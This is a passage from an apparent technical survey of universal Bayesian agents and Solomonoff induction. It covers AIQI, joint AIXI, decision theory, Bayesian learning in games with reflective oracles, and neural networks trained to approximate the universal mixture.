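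It also requires a grain of truth, meaning that each mixture must include the true distribution of AIQI's returns. That distribution depends on how AIQI acts, and therefore on the mixtures themselves. Reflective oracles again solve this problem when a program with access to the oracle can estimate the environment's probabilities.

The proof starts from dominance, which makes the forecasts of returns converge to the true ones. Because the agent sometimes acts at random, this also holds for actions it would otherwise avoid. When the agent chooses the action with the highest estimated return, it therefore has little to gain from changing any single action. The proof then follows the best policy for $L = N - H + 1$ steps. The total shortfall is at most the sum of the possible one-step gains over those steps plus $\gamma^L$. Discounting makes $\gamma^L$ small when $L$ is large, which is why $N$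 has to exceed $H$.

According to Kim and Lee, earlier work showed that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can meet this standard in general for $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. But this standard, like the one BayesExp meets, counts an agent as optimal once a random action has led it into a trap.

The same argument shows that Self-AIXI with occasional random actions becomes asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal without the "sensible off-policy" condition, though it still needs the grain of truth. In the two-pull game, the agent eventually pulls right first by chance. It then pulls right again, which only the policy with weight 0.2 predicted. That policy's weight rises sharply, and pulling right first becomes the better choice.

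AIQI can undervalue an action when it learns from a player who usually followed that action with a bad one. Suppose another player of the two-pull game followed a first right pull with a second only a fifth of the time. Rounds that began with a right pull then returned 0.2 on average, so AIQI estimates 0.2 for pulling right first and prefers left. AIXI lacks this weakness. Its environments predict what follows each sequence of pulls, so it can use the few rounds in which pulling right twice paid 1. Kim and Lee prove that, in some classes of environments, AIQI fails to learn good behaviour from another policy's history even though some policy could.

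### One mixture for actions and percepts

AIXI's hypotheses take actions as input and assign them no probability. Joint AIXI instead applies the universal mixture from ordinary Solomonoff induction to a single stream of alternating actions and percepts. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an earlier account of AIXI, suggested treating the agent's actions as random variables in this way.

Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ now gives a probability to the agent's next action as well as to the percept that follows it. When the agent considers an action $a$ after history $h$, the hypotheses have the weights

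$$w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\, \nu_i(ha)}{\xi(ha)},$$

and the forecast of the next percept is their average with these weights. The agent then plans as AIXI does.

Take two hypotheses with equal weights. The first gives action 1 a probability of 0.9 and predicts a reward of 1 whatever the agent does. The second gives action 1 a probability of 0.1 and predicts no reward whatever the agent does. If the agent takes action 1, the first hypothesis has weight

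$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9,$$

so the forecast of a reward is 0.9. For action 0 it is 0.1. If the action does not count as evidence, the weights stay at 0.5 and the forecast is 0.5 for both actions.

Now suppose action 1 carries a penalty of 0.2. Joint AIXI values action 1 at 0.7 and action 0 at 0.1, so it takes action 1. An agent that leaves the weights unchanged values them at 0.3 and 0.5, so it takes action 0. Under both hypotheses the action has no effect on the reward, so joint AIXI accepts the penalty only because taking action 1 would be evidence of a higher reward.

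Self-AIXI avoids this because it keeps separate mixtures over policies and environments. This is equivalent to splitting each hypothesis into a policy and an environment and giving all four combinations a weight of 1/4. Taking action 1 then raises the weight of one policy but leaves the chance of a reward at 0.5. Wyeth and Hutter show that, under this independence assumption, the mixture used to forecast percepts is equivalent to AIXI's up to a constant factor.

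### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers have long debated whether to count one's own action as evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the two positions with a hidden state $s$, which the action does not affect:

$$P(e \mid a) = \sum_s P(e \mid s, a)\, P(s \mid a), \qquad P(e \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_s P(e \mid s, a)\, P(s).$$

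*Evidential decision theory* uses the first formula and *causal decision theory* uses the second. They differ only in whether the action changes the probability of $s$. In the example above, $s$ is whichever hypothesis is true, and the first formula gives 0.9 while the second gives 0.5.

The standard example in favour of evidential decision theory is *Newcomb's problem*. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues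 cite, 31.4 per cent of philosophers favoured two boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured one.

One example that favors causal decision theory involves a parasite that makes people want to pet cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, but it is evidence of infection, so an agent that follows evidential decision theory would avoid it.

Joint AIXI's case looks more like the kitten example than Newcomb's problem, where the predictor's record of accuracy links the choice to the money. At the start, the mixture links action 1 to the reward only through prior weights and programs' predictions about an agent that none of them computes. Experience can correct a false link: if the agent takes action 1 and gets nothing, the weight of the first hypothesis drops to zero. The risk of acting on a false link is greatest when the reward comes late or the agent has only one chance.

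When an agent has several decisions ahead, evidential decision theory has two versions, because the agent can condition on its next action alone or on all the actions it plans to take. Suppose it plans to take action 1 twice, and each hypothesis gives that action the same probability both times. Conditioning on only the next action gives a forecast of 0.9 for the first reward, while conditioning on both gives about 0.99. Joint AIXI conditions on only the next action, which Wyeth and Hutter call "somewhat short-sighted".

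Defining Self-AIXI's action values involves a related choice about whether the agent's current action counts as evidence about its later ones. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) remarks that one definition makes the agent "a kind of one-step causal decision theorist". In the first lever example, the formula keeps the policy weights fixed when evaluating a right pull, and the pull is worth 1.32. If the pull also counted as evidence about the agent's next action, the probability of a second right pull would rise from 0.32 to 0.5, and the value of the first would rise to 1.5.

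### An environment that copies the action

No program on joint AIXI's list computes joint AIXI's own policy, so the convergence theorems that assume a true hypothesis is on the list do not apply to its history. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask what the mixture can learn if the actions can be any sequence, including the worst one. They start with perhaps the simplest interactive environment, in which the reward equals the action, which is 0 or 1.

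AIXI's mixture learns this environment no matter what the agent does. It gives copying some weight $w$, so its total log loss on the rewards never exceeds $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. For joint AIXI, the regret bound applies only to the combined loss on actions and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the copied rewards goes to zero, so its total loss on them is infinite.

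The proof relies on a result from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), which studies streams in which every even bit repeats the bit before it. If the odd bits are coin flips, the stream has a computable source, and the universal mixture's forecasts for the repeated bits converge to 1 with probability one. But for some uncomputable sequences of odd bits, the forecasts do not converge to 1.

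Rescaling the forecasts at each step so that they add up to one, as Solomonoff did, removes the failure. Lattimore and colleagues prove that if a computable rule predicts certain bits of a stream correctly, the rescaled forecasts for those bits converge to 1, however disorderly the rest of the stream is. The wrong bit's probability must therefore become negligible relative to the right bit's, so the probability that the right bit lacks before rescaling is assigned to the stream ending. If the mixture gives the right bit 0.7, the wrong bit 0.001 and the end of the stream 0.299, rescaling raises the right bit's probability to about 0.999.

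Wyeth and Hutter use this to prove that, for joint AIXI in any computable deterministic environment where the history never ends, the rescaled forecast for the actual next percept converges to 1 for every sequence of actions. They think it unlikely that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. Like the convergence theorem for AIXI, the theorem covers only the actions the agent takes, so it does not ensure that the agent will choose well.

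The negative theorem is similarly limited, because it shows that some sequence of actions defeats the unrescaled mixture, but joint AIXI might never choose that sequence. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that would avoid the problem. It keeps each hypothesis's forecasts of percepts but reweights the hypotheses only by how well they predicted percepts, so the agent's own actions are no longer evidence. This mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it, so its total loss in the copying environment is finite.

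## A repeated game against another player

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

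Suppose two people play ten rounds, and one of them uses a mixture of interactive environments to forecast the other's moves.

### The opponent as part of a hypothesis

Each of the forecaster's hypotheses combines the rules of the game with a strategy the opponent might follow. One such strategy is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move. The forecaster updates the weights of these hypotheses in the usual way as it observes the opponent's moves.

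The forecaster's own strategy set comes from the rules of the game. A strategy has to give a move after every sequence of moves the opponent might make. In ten rounds there are 1,023 such sequences, counting the empty one before the first round, so there are $2^{1023}$ strategies that never randomise. None of them has a weight in the mixture. Tit-for-tat can appear both as a hypothesis about the opponent and as a strategy open to the player, but a high weight on the hypothesis is no reason to adopt the strategy. Against tit-for-tat, several others do better or worse:

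| Player's moves | Player's points | Tit-for-tat's points |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 14 | 9 |
| Alternate, starting with a defection | 25 | 25 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 |
| Cooperate for nine rounds, then defect | 32 | 27 |

No sequence of moves earns more than 32 points. A defection before the last round gains at most 2 points immediately but loses at least 3 in the next round, when tit-for-tat retaliates. Tit-for-tat cannot retaliate after the last round.

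### The same forecasts, different moves

Suppose several players all know that their opponent plays tit-for-tat. They make the same correct predictions of how it would respond to any move, including moves they never make. A player who maximises points in the current round defects every time and earns 14. One who plans over all ten rounds, as AIXI does, earns 32. A player who maximises the two players' combined points always cooperates and earns 30, because this brings the combined total to 60, compared with 59 under the plan that earns 32. A player who only wants to finish as far ahead of the opponent as possible can choose any of the 512 sequences that end in a defection, including the ones that earn 14 and 32, because they all give a lead of 5.

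If the game has no last round, the best play depends on how much the player discounts the future. Defecting every time is best if the discount factor is below 1/4. Alternating, starting with a defection, is best between 1/4 and 2/3, and cooperating every time is best above 2/3.

All these players need forecasts of how the opponent would react. A player who applies ordinary Solomonoff induction only to the opponent's moves has only passive hypotheses. If the forecast probability of cooperation is $p$, defecting earns $1 + p$ more points than cooperating, so this player always defects. Tit-for-tat then cooperates once and defects nine times, which gives the player 14 points. The player's forecasts are excellent because the hypothesis "cooperate once, then defect forever" fits those moves perfectly.

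Even with interactive hypotheses, good forecasts may not determine the best way to play. Suppose the opponent either always cooperates or plays *grim trigger*, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects from then on. While the player cooperates, both hypotheses predict cooperation, so their weights don't change. If "always cooperate" has weight $q$, defecting from the start scores $14 + 36q$ points on average, and waiting until the last round to defect scores 32. Raising $q$ from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore changes the player's choice from cooperating for nine rounds to defecting at once.

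### An opponent who computes the forecast

*Matching pennies* is a simpler game with a harder opponent. Each player shows heads or tails. The matcher wins if the two sides agree, and the other player wins if they differ. Let the matcher forecast the opponent's move with a computable predictor and show the side with the higher probability. The opponent runs the same predictor and shows a side to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The matcher loses every round. (When the forecast is exactly one half, the opponent also has to know how the matcher breaks ties.)

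This opponent carries out the diagonal argument that Putnam published in 1963 as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. The matcher's predictor always gives at least one side a probability of one half or less. The opponent plays that side, so the predictor has a log loss of at least one bit in every round. Because the predictor is computable, the opponent's sequence of moves is computable too. Another predictor could therefore run the opponent's program and forecast every move with certainty, for a total log loss of zero.

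The argument works against every computable predictor because it uses only the predictor's program. Adding this opponent to the matcher's hypotheses produces a new predictor, which a new opponent can run and beat in the same way.

Sterkenburg presents the result as a conflict between requiring a universal predictor to learn every computable pattern and requiring it to be computable. The universal mixture meets the first requirement but is not computable, so no computer can play Putnam's strategy against it.

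A more patient opponent shows that no algorithm can approximate the ideal forecasts from below, even though one can do so for the mixture's probabilities for whole sequences. Suppose such an algorithm existed. The opponent could search for a number of 1s in a row after which the forecast for another 1 was certain to exceed one half. The search would succeed, because "only 1s from now on" is a computable pattern that the predictor must learn. The opponent would play that many 1s, then a 0, and start again. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet the predictor would give every 0 in it a probability below one half, which contradicts the convergence theorem. The estimates that are available can fall as well as rise, so the opponent can't be certain that the forecast exceeds one half just because the current estimate does.

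Sterkenburg adds that a weaker standard of computability would not remove the conflict. If the competing predictors include all the limit-computable ones, then by the same argument no limit-computable predictor can be universal among them.

### A grain of truth

Putnam's opponent knows the matcher's program, but not vice versa. If both players instead try to predict and respond to each other by running each other's programs, neither calculation finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* compares this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to deduce which cup holds the poison from what his rival would expect him to think.

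The players could instead use mixtures over each other's possible strategies. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a theorem about mixtures that contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives positive weight to the strategy the other actually uses. The theorem covers games that repeat forever. Each player knows their own payoffs but not necessarily the other's, sees all the moves, and maximises expected discounted reward under their own beliefs.

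Under these conditions, play comes to resemble a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by switching to another. More exactly, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, it comes to resemble an *$\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching. This happens because dominance makes each player's forecasts of future play converge to the truth, and the best response to a nearly correct forecast is close to the best response to the real opponent.

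It is hard to find a collection of strategies that satisfies the condition. If a player's hypotheses are the strategies in some collection, the collection must also contain the best response to a mixture of them, because the other player has to give that response some weight. Kalai and Lehrer's example for the Prisoner's Dilemma contains grim trigger and its impatient variants, which cooperate until a set round $t$ or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever.

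This collection contains its own best responses. Once anyone has defected, every strategy in it predicts defection for ever, so the best reply is also to defect for ever. Before that, the only question is when to stop cooperating. Suppose a player with discount factor $\gamma$ is sure that the opponent will cooperate in this round, and gives probability $h$ to a defection in the next. Waiting one round before defecting costs 2 points now and gains 4 in the next round if the opponent is still cooperating, so waiting is better than defecting at once if

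$$4\gamma(1-h) > 2.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this holds whenever $h$ is below 4/9. After some finite time, two such players either both cooperate forever or both defect forever. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria if the players are patient enough, and the priors determine which one they reach.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that once tit-for-tat is added, the collection no longer contains every player's best strategy. A player with $\gamma = 0.5$ who is nearly certain of facing tit-for-tat does best by alternating, and the enlarged collection contains no such strategy. Leike and colleagues consider this typical, since a Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than the environments on its list.

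John Nachbar proved in 1997 that for many games, including matching pennies, no collection can meet all of these requirements:

- The players learn to predict each other's moves.
- The collection stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every strategy that randomises, the collection has a deterministic one that makes only moves to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
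- Each player always has a nearly best response in the collection.

In matching pennies, two players with deterministic strategies cannot both learn to predict each other perfectly and respond well, because both would have to win the same round and only one can. The theorem does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is always the better move in a single round.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a related obstacle in 2001. They considered a version of matching pennies with a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, added to each payoff. The values of heads and tails are almost never exactly equal in this game, so a player who maximises expected reward has no reason to randomise. Foster and Young concluded that such players almost never learn to predict each other.

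### Reflective oracles

The solution by Leike and colleagues gives all players access to a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions of the form "does machine $T$, given input $x$, output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" The machine may toss coins and may itself consult the oracle. The answer is "yes" if the probability is above $p$ and "no" if it is below. If the probability equals $p$, the answer may be random.

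The oracle avoids Putnam's argument because it can answer at random. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answered "yes" 70 per cent of the time, the machine would output 1 with probability 0.3, and the only correct answer would be "no". If the oracle always answered "no", the machine would always output 1, and the correct answer would be "yes". The only consistent answer is a fair coin toss, because the machine then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the definition permits a random answer in that case.

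When a machine never outputs anything, the oracle's answers assign the missing probability to the possible outputs, which turns each semimeasure into a measure.

The collection of strategies now consists of everything a machine with this oracle can do. It includes all computable strategies, and also the best responses to mixtures over the collection. To choose between moves $\alpha$ and $\beta$, whose values $V$ lie between 0 and 1, a player constructs a machine that outputs 1 with probability

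$$\tfrac12\big(V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1\big)$$

and asks whether this is above one half. If $\alpha$ is worth 0.6 and $\beta$ is worth 0.4, the probability is 0.6, so the answer is "yes" and the player chooses $\alpha$. If the moves are worth the same, the probability is exactly one half, and the random answer makes the player randomise. A player of matching pennies can therefore mix heads and tails although the decision rule is only to maximise expected reward.

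Nachbar's theorem does not apply to this collection because the collection does not meet its requirement about deterministic strategies. One strategy in the collection uses a numbered list of all machines and, in round $t$, does the opposite of what machine $t$ would do. Every deterministic strategy in the collection is on the list, so this strategy makes the opposite move to each of them in at least one round. Foster and Young's result does not apply either, because the collection is countable, so payoffs cannot vary by arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle's treatment of machines that never halt affects the forecasts enough to make two moves exactly equal in value.

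Leike and colleagues also proved that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. Their algorithm takes a list of all questions and gives provisional answers to the first $k$ of them, with probabilities in steps of $2^{-k}$. It runs the machines for $k$ steps to check for contradictions, then moves on to $k+1$. If no consistent extension exists, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. Each stage has finitely many options, so every answer eventually settles, though nobody can tell when. Wyeth and Hutter think agents with such an oracle may be underappreciated, but they regard the agents' unlimited computing power as a serious limitation.

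### What converges

In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor extended this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They constructed the strategy collection that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem needs, which the 2016 paper had not done explicitly, and showed that the players do not have to know that the others are Bayesian. The results depend on what the players know and how they choose:

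| Game | How the players choose | What the theorems establish |
|---|---|---|
| Known and repeated, with all moves visible | Highest expected reward under a mixture that dominates the collection | With probability one, play eventually resembles an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium |
| Unknown, any computable game | Highest expected reward | No general convergence |
| Unknown, any computable game | Thompson sampling | The probability that each strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response approaches 1 |

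Leike and colleagues illustrate the failure in unknown games with matching pennies. Neither player knows the rules or that there is another player. Each has a dogmatic prior, which gives high probability to never receiving any reward again if the player departs from a fixed policy. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the opponent always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds but could win all of them by always showing heads. The opponent could also win every round, by showing the opposite of the matcher's pattern. Each player keeps to its policy because of its prior, even though the true environment is among those it considers possible.

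A player who uses *Thompson sampling* draws one environment at random according to the posterior weights, follows that environment's best policy for a while, and then draws again. The random draws lead the player to try actions that a maximiser would avoid. The players' strategies are limit-computable, and the theorem covers both cooperative and competitive games.

As with the standards for BayesExp and AIQI, a player can meet this standard after falling into a trap. Suppose the opponent plays grim trigger in an endless Prisoner's Dilemma, and a Thompson sampler draws the hypothesis that the opponent always cooperates, so it defects. The opponent then defects in every later round, and the sampler meets the standard with 1 point per round, when it could have had 3 by cooperating from the start.

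All of these results require the players to share the same oracle. The 2025 paper describes this assumption as hard to justify for people, but suggests that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture. Without the grain of truth, the case for playing a Nash equilibrium is weak. If an opponent has chosen "rock" in most games of rock, paper, scissors, a player has good reason to choose "paper", although the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random.

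### Playing against a copy

The theorems about Bayesian players in known games assume that each player treats the other's strategy as independent of their own. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by researchers at Google and several universities, drops this assumption. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent's own policy and any other agents. Like joint AIXI, the agent treats its own choice as evidence, here about what similar agents will do.

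The paper's main example is the *Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which two identical copies of an agent play each other. With the payoffs above, suppose an agent believes that whichever move it makes, the other player will make the same one with probability $s$. Cooperating is then worth $3s$ points in a single round and defecting is worth $s + 5(1-s)$. Cooperating is better if

$$3s > 5 - 4s, \qquad \text{that is, if } s > \tfrac57.$$

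An agent that is sure of facing its twin has $s = 1$, so it expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates. If the agent does not count its choice as evidence of the other player's choice, defecting is always better.

In a ten-round game, two players who both maximise their own points, and know this about each other, will defect in the last round. Nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Each gets 10 points, while twins who reason from their similarity get 30 each. Against tit-for-tat, however, the embedded agent has no reason to cooperate in the last round once it knows the opponent's strategy, because its own last move is then no evidence about the opponent's.

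The paper also argues that agents can expect similarity without a special assumption. If one agent takes 500 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it might take 520 bits, while a universe with two unrelated agents of that size takes about 1,000. A simplicity prior therefore gives much more weight to the universe with the copies. The paper proves that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. But this may be far less information than cooperation needs, since $s$ must exceed 5/7 in this game. Also, two agents that always defect are as easy to describe as two that always cooperate.

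The paper defines two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best response given the true similarities between the agents. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, it is the best response given the agent's beliefs about those similarities. With a grain of truth, which the framework again obtains from reflective oracles, the agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria. They may therefore still be wrong about how the other would have responded to moves they did not make. For example, an agent that wrongly expects a stranger to mirror its choice can cooperate and get 0.

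### Giving extra weight to good play

Game theorists usually assume that players choose well. One suggestion for predicting people in games is to build this assumption into the prior. The modified prior still favors short programs, as Solomonoff's does, but it also gives extra weight to programs under which each player takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

The bonus changes the forecasts, as a small example shows. After nine rounds of mutual cooperation, let three hypotheses about the opponent remain:

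| Opponent's strategy | Usual prior weight | With a sixteenfold bonus for good play |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 8/32 | 8/32 |
| Tit-for-tat | 4/32 | 4/32 |
| Tit-for-tat for nine rounds, then defect | 1/32 | 16/32 |
| **Forecast of a defection in round ten** | **0.08** | **0.57** |

The third strategy gets the bonus because it is the best response to tit-for-tat. Both columns use the same observations and update rule, so the difference comes entirely from the prior. Since the bonus multiplies a weight by at most 16, the total log losses of the two mixtures differ by at most 4 bits. If an opponent plays well, the usual mixture will therefore learn this too. The bonus mainly affects the first few forecasts, making them better against good players and worse against others.

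Solomonoff's prior sets its weights from code lengths alone, but assigning the bonus in the new prior also requires the opponent's payoffs and an account of what the opponent expects. For example, the best strategy against someone who always cooperates is to defect from the start, so the bonus would go to a different program.

If the opponent forms expectations with the same prior, the definition becomes circular. One could stop the calculation after a fixed number of levels, but the answer may then depend on that number. In matching pennies, an opponent who expects the matcher to show heads will show tails. A matcher who expects that will also show tails, and an opponent who expects that will show heads. The predicted move keeps reversing, however many levels one adds. A reflective oracle could provide consistent expectations, but the prior itself would then depend on the oracle.

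## A neural network trained to imitate the mixture

No computer can calculate the universal mixture's forecasts, but researchers can train a neural network to give similar ones. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Training changes them a little at a time to lower the network's average loss on a large set of examples. Parameters therefore persist or disappear according to how well they perform, which is the kind of selection that people often imagine inside Solomonoff induction. Here it takes place outside the mixture, before the network starts on the sequence it has to predict. (Programmers often call the parameters "weights", but they are not weights on hypotheses.)

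### Random programs as training data

This line of work began with *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024), which trained networks on the output of random programs. The programs run on a universal machine with seven instructions, which move along a memory tape, change the number stored there, jump to another part of the program, or print. The researchers ran each program for up to 1,000 steps and kept at most 256 printed symbols. Each network read the output one symbol at a time and gave a probability to each of the 17 possible next symbols. Training lowered its log loss over 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences, or 64 million in all.

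The outputs of random programs follow a mixture like $M$, because the chance of drawing a program is its prior weight. The limits on program length, running time and output make this mixture computable, and it approaches $M$ as the limits grow. When a program stopped printing early, the loss counted only the symbols it had printed. Suppose that after a given initial string, half of the programs print a 1, a quarter print a 0 and a quarter stop. The best forecast then gives 1 a probability of 2/3, so the network's target is the rescaled version of the mixture.

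Most programs drawn uniformly at random print nothing interesting. The mixture stays universal under almost any other computable way of drawing programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues could look for a better one. They found one that yields 137 times as many interesting programs.

They tested five architectures, each in three sizes. Four were recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update an internal memory: a simple version, the more capable LSTM, and two with an extra stack or tape for storage. The fifth was the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. They also trained the networks on two other kinds of data:

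| Training data | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sources that depend on the last few bits | Context tree weighting, the exact Bayesian mixture | The largest Transformer and LSTM match it or come very close |
| 15 tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings | The correct answers | Larger networks do better, and the largest Transformer does best |
| Random programs | An upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss | All the networks beat the limit, and larger ones generally do better |

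The first row is the strongest evidence because an algorithm can calculate the mixture's forecasts exactly. For random programs, the limit is the length in bits of a shortened version of the program that produced the sequence. The ideal mixture beats this limit too, because it adds up every program that prints the sequence, so comparing a network with the limit doesn't show how close the network comes to the ideal.

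Networks trained only on random programs also had some success with the other data. Transformers became slightly more accurate on the 15 tasks, and LSTMs transferred best to the sources with short memories. Grau-Moya and colleagues think this suggests that the networks learned widely useful patterns, but acknowledge that they cannot guarantee universality.

### Why the lowest average loss belongs to the mixture

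Nothing in this training procedure refers to hypotheses or Bayes' theorem. The mixture comes from the way the procedure draws its examples. It picks a source $\nu$ with probability $w_\nu$, then a sequence $x$ from that source, so $x$ turns up with probability $\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$. The expected log loss of a predictor $\rho$ is therefore

$$\sum_x \xi(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{\rho(x)} \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_x \xi(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{\xi(x)}}_{\text{same for every predictor}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x \xi(x) \log_2 \frac{\xi(x)}{\rho(x)}}_{\text{gap}}.$$

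The gap is a relative entropy, which is zero if $\rho$ gives every sequence the same probability as $\xi$ and positive otherwise. The mixture is therefore the only predictor that minimizes expected loss.

Suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.8, and half from a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.2. Each sequence has two tosses.

| Predictor | First forecast for 1 | After a 1 | After a 0 | Average loss |
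|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of the two coins | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.90 bits |
| Always one half | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 bits |
| The first coin | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.64 bits |

The last predictor uses one of the two true hypotheses and does worst. To match the mixture, a network only has to learn that 68 per cent of the training sequences that start with a 1 continue with another 1. After a 1, the coins have posterior weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the Bayesian forecast is the same, $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$.

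A source's prior weight is its share of the training data. If 90 per cent of the sequences came from the first coin, the best first forecast would be 0.74.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that reviews this and related work, gives two conditions for the argument. Some setting of the network's parameters must reproduce the mixture's forecasts, and training must find that setting. Real networks meet both only approximately.

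### Training and reading

Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed. The network still adapts to a new sequence, but by a different process:

| | Training | Reading one sequence |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The parameters | The network's internal memory |
| Data | Millions of sequences from many sources | The symbols received so far |
| What drives the change | Average log loss across the sources | How well each source would explain those symbols |
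| Where the prior comes from | Each source's share of the data | The parameters, which training has already set |

The last two entries in the right-hand column describe a network whose forecasts match the mixture's. In the coin example, its forecasts change after a 1 as if the first coin's weight had risen from 0.5 to 0.8, although no number inside the network has to equal 0.8. Researchers have sometimes found a match in the internal state as well. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which the internal state of an LSTM trained on coin tosses corresponded to the counts of heads and tails, which are all an exact Bayesian predictor needs.

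After training, a surprising symbol in the new sequence shifts the network's forecasts towards sources that would have predicted it, but doesn't change the parameters. During training, a large loss on one source changes parameters that the network uses for every source. Training still selects parameters for low log loss on the next symbol, which involves no choice among actions in the world.

Young (2026) writes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that Solomonoff induction models only the reading process. Joining all the training sequences into a single stream for it to read can introduce patterns that the source did not produce. For example, if someone had sorted the sequences alphabetically, the predictor would learn to predict that the next one comes late in the alphabet.

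Young therefore proposes a mixture over universal machines. It multiplies each machine's weight by the probability it gave to each training sequence, so the order of the sequences doesn't matter. For a single sequence, these mixtures are exactly the same class of predictors as ordinary Solomonoff induction. Training in this ideal version also reweights hypotheses by likelihood, whereas real training adjusts one set of parameters.

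### Where the match holds and where it breaks

The follow-up also reports tests on a coin whose bias changes at unannounced times. The exact Bayesian predictor has to estimate both the current bias and when it last changed. LSTMs and Transformers trained on such data came within about 0.01 nats (roughly 0.014 bits) of that predictor's total log loss over 256 tosses. The networks also kept the prior they had learned, so those trained with one rule for when the bias changes did worse on data that followed another rule, as the exact predictor for the first rule does.

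A network that matches the mixture on sequences like its training data can fail to match it on other data. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 symbols from the sources with short memories, then tested them on sequences of 1,024. The LSTMs got somewhat worse, and the Transformers failed badly, probably because they had never had to represent such late positions. Context tree weighting works equally well at any length. Agreement with the mixture on sequences like the training data is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a general procedure for weighting hypotheses.

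Genewein and colleagues split a network's loss on a source into the sum of the source's own randomness, the ideal mixture's regret, and the gap between the mixture and the network. They write this gap as an average over sequences drawn from the mixture. For a single source, however, the average should be over that source's sequences, and the two averages can differ greatly if the source is rare in the mixture.

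### A small average gap and a large error

Qian Li and Shang-Hua Teng measured this difference in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose a trained predictor's expected log loss over a whole sequence is at most $\eta$ bits above the mixture's. For a source with prior weight $w$, they prove that the predictor's total expected squared error is at most

$$1.1 \left( \log_2 \frac1w + \frac{\eta}{w} \right),$$

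where 1.1 is a rounded constant. The first term is of the same order as the limit in Solomonoff's 1978 theorem. The second is the price of imperfect training. When sources occur as often as their prior weights imply, the average extra error is at most $0.7\,\eta$.

For $\eta = 0.01$ and a source with a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, $\eta/w$ is about 10,500, while the ideal mixture's total error on this source is at most about 14. An error of 10,500 on this source is consistent with an average extra error of order 0.01, because the source makes up about a millionth of the data and so adds only about 0.01 to the average.

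The average result follows from a fact about squared distances. The mixture's forecast is the posterior-weighted mean of the sources' forecasts. With the same weights, the average squared distance from the sources' forecasts to any number equals their average squared distance to the mean, plus the squared distance from the mean to that number. Replacing the mixture with another predictor therefore increases the average by exactly the squared distance between the two predictors' forecasts. This increase is small on average when $\eta$ is small.

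To show that the large error on a rare source can really occur, Li and Teng build a flawed predictor:

1. Choose a source that always prints the same sequence, and a beginning $y$ of that sequence to which the mixture gives a small probability $q$.
2. Copy the mixture's forecasts everywhere except after $y$.
3. After $y$, forecast one half for each of the next $N$ bits, for as long as the stream follows the chosen sequence.

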